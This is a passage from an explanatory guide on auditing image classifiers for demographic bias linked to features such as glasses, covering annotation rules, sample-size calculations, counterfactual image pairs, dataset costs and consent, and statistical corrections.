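2. Write an annotation rule for each feature, so that everyone who labels the pictures agrees on what counts as glasses.
3. Cross each feature with the demographic groups. Three age bands and two genders make six groups, so glasses need 12 cells.
4. Fill every cell with pictures.
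5. Have people check the pictures for unintended differences.
6. Measure the feature detection rate and feature reliance in each group.
7. Repeat the procedure when the model changes.

Researchers have carried out most of these steps, but in separate studies. Teotia and colleagues listed the features of particular models, as did Vitry and colleagues. Xiang and colleagues gave their annotators written guidelines with examples. Balakrishnan and colleagues crossed hair length with skin tone and gender, and had people rate every picture. Ramesh and colleagues compared the effect of sunglasses between groups. Raji and Buolamwini retested products after their makers updated them.

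None of these studies started from one model's feature list and then collected test examples for every combination of feature and group, so the full sequence is an inference from their methods. Measuring how often an image model detects an accessory in each group is also an inference, adapted from Tian and colleagues' work on text.

### Annotation rules

The rule for glasses has to specify how to label sunglasses, glasses pushed up onto the head, and rimless glasses that are barely visible at the picture's resolution. Sunglasses should have their own label, so that the results don't mix them with other glasses the way FACET's do.

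A badly chosen rule can create a difference between groups. Suppose the model seems to respond only to dark frames, and the rule defines "dark" as darker than the wearer's eyebrows. The same brown frame would then count as dark on a blond person and light on a black-haired one. Using a printed colour chart to define "dark" avoids this problem.

Annotators disagree even when they have guidelines. Xiang and colleagues had three companies label the same 70 images several times. For attributes such as hairstyle, agreement was above 80% within a company but only about 70% between companies. An auditor should therefore not give images of older people to one company and images of younger people to another, since differences in how the companies label would look like a difference between the age groups.

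### How many pictures each cell needs

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a general formula. If both cells are the same size, each needs

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

pictures, where p₁ is the accuracy without glasses and p₂ the accuracy with them. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power. For a fall from 95% to 90%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 pictures per cell. Six groups with and without glasses would need 5,160.

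Showing that the fall exceeds some tolerated amount takes more pictures than showing that it exists. If the tolerance is two points, the denominator becomes 0.03², and each cell needs about 1,200 pictures. Measuring missed smiles instead of overall accuracy also takes more pictures, because only smiling people count. If half the people in each cell are smiling, the number of pictures needed per cell rises from the original 430 to about 860.

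Extra pictures of people without glasses can make up for a shortage of glasses wearers only up to a point. With 350 wearers, the auditor needs about 770 people without glasses. With fewer than about 280 wearers, no number of people without glasses is enough, because the uncertainty about the wearers alone is too large.

These figures also assume that every picture shows a different person. If a model fails on one picture of someone, it will probably fail on others. With m pictures per person and a correlation of ρ between results for the same person, the auditor has to multiply the number of pictures by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. FHIBE has about six pictures per main participant. If ρ were 0.5, the auditor would need about 1,500 pictures of 250 people to learn as much as from 430 pictures of 430 different people.

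#### Counterfactual pairs

Counterfactual pairs usually need fewer pictures, because each person serves as their own comparison. What matters is how many answers change when the glasses go on. If a share w of the pairs turn from right to wrong and a share r from wrong to right, the auditor needs about

n = 7.85 × (w + r) / (w − r)²

pairs. When 6% turn wrong and 1% turn right, accuracy again falls by five points, but about 220 pairs per group are enough. Six groups need 1,320 pairs, or 2,640 pictures.

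Poor editing can cancel this advantage. Suppose the editor also makes small random changes to the pictures, so that 12% of the model's answers change from right to wrong and 7% change from wrong to right. Accuracy still falls by five points, but the auditor now needs about 600 pairs, or 1,200 pictures, which is more than the 860 in two separate cells of 430.

Scores are more informative than labels. If glasses lower the smile score by 0.05 on average, and the change varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.15, about 70 pairs are enough to detect it.

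Comparing the effect of glasses between two groups takes roughly twice as many pictures per group as measuring it in one group, because both effects are uncertain. Detecting a five-point difference between the groups' effects takes about 440 pairs per group. The real difference may well be smaller. If glasses cause a five-point drop for older people and a 2.5-point drop for younger people, the auditor needs four times as many pairs, or about 1,760 per group. Detection rates are easier to compare if the gap is large. With about 200 wearers per group, the auditor will usually find a difference between 90% and 80%.

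All these calculations require a guess at the result. Singh and colleagues suggest running a small pilot study and pooling its data with the main study's to avoid a bias that can arise when pilot results shape the main data collection.

### Three sources of pictures

| Source | Cost | Realism | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing photographs with new labels | Low, if enough photographs exist | Real faces and real glasses | Wearers' age, pose, lighting and surroundings |
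| Volunteers photographed with and without glasses | High | Real, but posed | Little, if they take both pictures in one sitting |
| Edited or generated pictures | Low | Depends on the software | Apparent age, hair or expression, perhaps more in some groups |

At FACET's rate of about 11% wearers, an auditor has to screen about 3,900 photographs to find 430 wearers in one group. Relabelling them is cheap: three ratings per photograph for all six groups would cost about $840 at Balakrishnan and colleagues' price of 1.2 cents per rating. Finding 3,900 suitable photographs of, say, women over 60 is harder. Even with enough photographs, the comparison wouldn't show what caused a difference.

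Edited pictures cost little more. At the same price, an auditor would pay about $1,300 to check 2,640 of them, with five people rating eight attributes of each picture. If 70% of the pictures were unusable, checking would cost about $4,200.

None of the studies above used photographs of volunteers from many groups with and without an accessory. The closest example is the Bavarian journalists' test, which used one actress. An auditor who tried this on a larger scale would have to decide whose glasses to use. Lending everyone the same few frames makes detection rates comparable between groups, while letting people bring their own shows how the model handles the glasses they actually wear.

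A reasonable compromise is to edit pictures for every cell and photograph a smaller number of volunteers from each group as a check.

#### What FHIBE paid for consent

For FHIBE, a dataset of pictures collected from volunteers, Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI bought 28,703 images from three companies for nearly $308,500, an average of $10.75 each. Quality checks, legal work and a data platform added about $450,000. These sums don't include the cost of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project, at least part-time, over two to three years.

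Only 10,318 images reached the published set. The team rejected 6,868 for poor quality or for not meeting the specifications, and 5,855 because of problems with consent or copyright forms. They later removed another 3,848 that looked suspicious, for example because the same picture appeared online. Buying the images therefore cost about $30 per published image, or about $74 with the fixed costs. At $30 each, 2,640 usable pictures would cost about $79,000.

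According to *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), the invitation to participants stated the pay range and explained that the pictures and demographic details would be public. It also warned that strangers might misuse them, for example to make deepfakes. Everyone signed a consent form before taking part. Participants had to earn at least the local minimum wage for their time, and the median payment for people in the pictures was 12 times that.

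Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Sony aims to process each request within 30 days, then publishes a new version of the dataset and tells users to delete the old one. Withdrawal can't undo research or software that already used the pictures. Where possible, Sony replaces a withdrawn picture with one of a similar person, matching pronouns, age group and ancestry. For a tailored test set, the replacement would also have to match on glasses, or a few withdrawals could leave a rare combination of traits with no pictures.

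Higher pay may have attracted fraud. The companies offered more for people who were hard to recruit, such as older people, and the excluded images were more likely to show older people. Xiang and colleagues can only speculate about the reason, but the problem affects the cells that are hardest to fill. Photographing people in person would make it much harder to submit someone else's picture.

FHIBE isn't suitable for every audit. Its terms forbid using it to evaluate emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and certain high-risk systems in the workplace. They would probably rule out testing a product such as Retorio's, and perhaps a smile classifier. The pictures are also easier than most because people are usually close to the camera and centred. Many models scored better on them than on photographs from the web.

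### Checking the pictures

Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, generated the faces for their test set so that each demographic group had the same number of pictures, 1,700 out of 10,200. They made six versions of each random starting face: Black, white and East Asian, each as a man and a woman. They then varied the pose, lighting, age and expression in the same way for every version.

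An annotator judged whether the six versions of each starting face looked real and belonged to the intended groups. Only 300 of the 1,000 starting faces passed, and the researchers kept the 100 most varied. Nine people then rated each picture for attributes including age, expression and skin type, and nine judged whether each pair of pictures showed the same person. All three face-matching models tested made the fewest errors on white faces.

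The set contains 10,200 pictures but only 100 starting faces, so it has much less independent information than 10,200 unrelated faces would. To learn how to change race and gender, Liang and colleagues used an existing classifier to label 100,000 generated faces. Balakrishnan and colleagues had generally avoided this, because a classifier's own biases can affect the edits. The later human ratings reduce that risk for the attributes they covered.

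For a glasses test, raters should not know which pictures the auditor edited, and they should answer questions about age, expression, hair, make-up and earrings as well as glasses. An open question about other changes might catch something the auditor didn't think to list, like the earrings that Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed too late. The auditor should also report how many pairs the raters rejected in each cell. If they reject half the pairs of older women and a tenth of the pairs of younger men, the remaining older women may be the ones whose glasses are easiest to draw, and perhaps easiest to detect.

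### Testing many features

An auditor who tests 20 features in six groups makes 120 comparisons. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, about six would look significant even if the model used none of the features. The Bonferroni correction, which Xiang and colleagues used, lowers the threshold to about 0.0004 here. To keep 80% power at that threshold, the auditor needs about 1,050 separate pictures per cell instead of 430, or 535 pairs per group instead of 220.

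Limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported problems that are false, is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It suits a first round of testing, where the auditor can recheck each reported feature with new pictures. Bonferroni is a better fit for a final report in which the auditor accuses a company of bias.

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) applies false discovery control, which limits the average share of false reports, to overlapping groups. In a test on census data with samples of only 100 people and the limit set at 10%, that share was at most 4.5%. The researchers also searched the records of 6,781 people scored by COMPAS, a US tool that predicts reoffending, checking all combinations of race, sex and age for false positive rates at least 5% above the average. Earlier work had found high rates for Black defendants, and the new search also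 flagged nearly every group under 25.

Some cells are too small for any result to be significant. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how extreme a group's results must be, given its size, to count as evidence of bias. Suppose a model rejects half of all applicants and all four members of one group. This would happen by chance 6.25% of the time, so it isn't significant at the 5% level. With 120 comparisons and a Bonferroni correction, the group would need at least 12 members, all rejected. The auditor should list cells that are too small as untested, since readers could otherwise take the lack of a significant result as a sign of fairness.

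### Wrong labels and missing groups

Mistakes in the glasses labels usually make the effect look smaller. Suppose the model is right for 95% of people without glasses and 90% of people with them, but 20% of the pictures labelled "glasses" show bare faces. The measured accuracy for wearers is then 91%, and the gap shrinks from five points to four. Detecting the smaller gap takes about 635 pictures per cell instead of 430. If only the labels for older people have these errors, the same true effect will look a point smaller in the older group than in the younger one.

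*Fairness is in the details* (Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes, 2025) presents a statistical test that allows for labelling errors by classifiers. People label 100 to 1,000 pictures by hand to find what share of the classifier's labels are wrong. The test then randomly changes that share of the automatic labels, repeats the comparison many times and takes the median p-value.

The correction makes the test more lenient. In 126 comparisons of women's and men's ages and skin types in two picture collections, it changed 88 results, 84 of them towards finding no difference. Lafargue and colleagues accept this because they don't want false alarms to discourage companies from using the test, but an auditor looking for harm has more reason to worry about missing it.

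The test also checks whether a collection is balanced, not whether a model makes mistakes. An auditor could adapt it by changing glasses labels at random, but adding errors doesn't recover the true gap. In the example above, if a hand check finds that 20% of the "glasses" labels are wrong, the auditor can divide the measured gap of four points by 0.8 to recover the original five. The auditor should do this check separately in each group.

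If a test set has no demographic labels, counterfactual pairs can still show how much the model relies on glasses on average, but not whether the effect differs between groups. Volunteers can report their own age and gender. For existing photographs, raters can record only how old someone looks, and generated faces have only an apparent age. Labels from a classifier are riskier because the classifier may share the faults of the model under test.

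*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) tested a different effect of missing labels. Tomar used US census data to compare several methods for making a model fairer, and recorded which one an audit would recommend. Hiding race and sex labels from the methods changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with complete labels and a new random seed changed it in 53.8%. The reruns also drew different samples of people, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

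Tomar kept the labels to measure the results, so his study doesn't show that an auditor can manage without them. But a report should include a baseline, because the worst-off combination of race and sex changed 58.4% of the time between his complete-label runs that differed only in their random seed. Before naming older women with glasses as the worst-served group, an auditor should check that a new set of pictures gives the same result.

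### Limited access and fewer queries

What an auditor can measure depends on their access to the model. An auditor who sees only the model's labels can count changed answers, which takes about 220 pairs per group in the example above. Access to the model's scores lowers that number to about 70. To measure detection rates directly, the auditor also needs the model's internal responses.

Some auditors must use whatever records a company provides. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated such audits with models that predicted reoffending and health insurance coverage. In one case, the true gap between Black and white people was seven percentage points, but more than 10% of 1,000-record samples showed a gap in the opposite direction, as did 25% of 500-record samples. The researchers retrained the model for each split of the data, which adds variation, so an audit of one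 fixed model would probably make this error less often.

Adding random noise to protect privacy distorted the results less. A company can publish a table of right and wrong answers for each group, with each count altered slightly. With 1,000 records and a moderate privacy setting, which typically changes a count by about two, the results were still reliable. That change hardly matters in a cell with 43 errors among 430 pictures, but it could hide the result in a cell of nine. The table would show errors tied to glasses only if the company had labelled which pictures include them.

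An auditor who pays for each query can choose the most informative ones. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) did this for language models in *Audit Me If You Can*. Their program trains two imitations of the model, both consistent with its answers so far. One makes the gap between groups as large as possible, and the other makes it as small as possible. The program then submits to the model the texts on which the imitations disagree most, and repeats the process until the two gaps are close.

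For a hate-speech detector, the method needed 144 queries to estimate the gap to within 0.02, compared with 5,956 when sampling evenly from each group. This was its best result, on a model that the researchers had deliberately made very biased. On GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model, it needed 340 queries instead of 1,748. The saving on that model was smaller with a looser target of 0.05, where the method needed 148 queries instead of 212.

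The method chooses from a large pool of texts, about 50,000 in each test, that already have labels and group information. It reduces the number of queries but not the work of preparing the pool. For a glasses audit, taking and checking the pictures will usually cost far more than submitting them, so the saving matters mainly for slow or expensive products and for frequent retests. Someone would also have to adapt the imitations to images.

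A company might also alter its answers when it suspects an audit. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, submit several similar inputs and take the most common answer. When answers on COMPAS data had a 40% chance of being altered, their average error over five runs rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. They tested tables of data, not pictures, and the method assumes that the company alters fewer than half its answers. A company that recognises a published test set could alter all its answers, so some of the pictures should be new.

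### Comparing models and training to the test

Scores from different tailored test sets are not comparable. Suppose an auditor tests one smile classifier for glasses and lipstick and finds a largest gap of six points. The auditor then tests another for hats and background colour and finds a largest gap of three. The second classifier isn't necessarily fairer, because the auditor hasn't tested it with glasses. Comparing such scores would also reward developers whose models are hard to inspect, since the auditor would find fewer features to test.

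A developer who has the test pictures can train the model to give the right answers on them while it still fails with other glasses frames. FHIBE's terms ban using its images for training, except to develop methods of detecting or reducing bias. The auditor can't keep the feature secret, because the developer has to know that glasses matter in order to fix the fault. The auditor can therefore publish the feature list, the annotation rules and some sample pairs, but keep the rest of the pictures private. After the developer changes the model, the auditor tests it with new faces and new frames.

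A shared core set with a supplement for each model would address both problems, though none of the studies above has tested this proposal. The core would use the same pictures and groups for every model and cover common attributes, such as glasses, hats, headscarves, make-up, hair length and beards. Six attributes in six groups make 36 comparisons, each needing about 460 pairs after a Bonferroni correction. All six attributes can use the same unedited faces, so the core would need about 2,760 of these and 16,560 edited copies. Some combinations, such as women with beards, would be hard to edit convincingly.

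The supplement would cover features found in one model, such as dark frames or a patterned background. Once the pictures exist, testing other models on them requires only more queries. If dark frames affect several models, they belong in the core. Most of the budget should go to the core when a buyer is choosing between products, and to the supplement when a developer is trying to fix one.

A new version of the model may use different features, so it needs a new list. The auditor should also rerun the old supplement to see whether the effect of glasses has gone. Besides checking the gap, the auditor should compare each cell's accuracy with its earlier value, because a smile classifier that became equally bad for people with and without glasses would also have no gap. Tomar found that one common repair, setting a separate threshold for each group, lowered both overall accuracy and the worst-off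 group's accuracy by 13.3 points.
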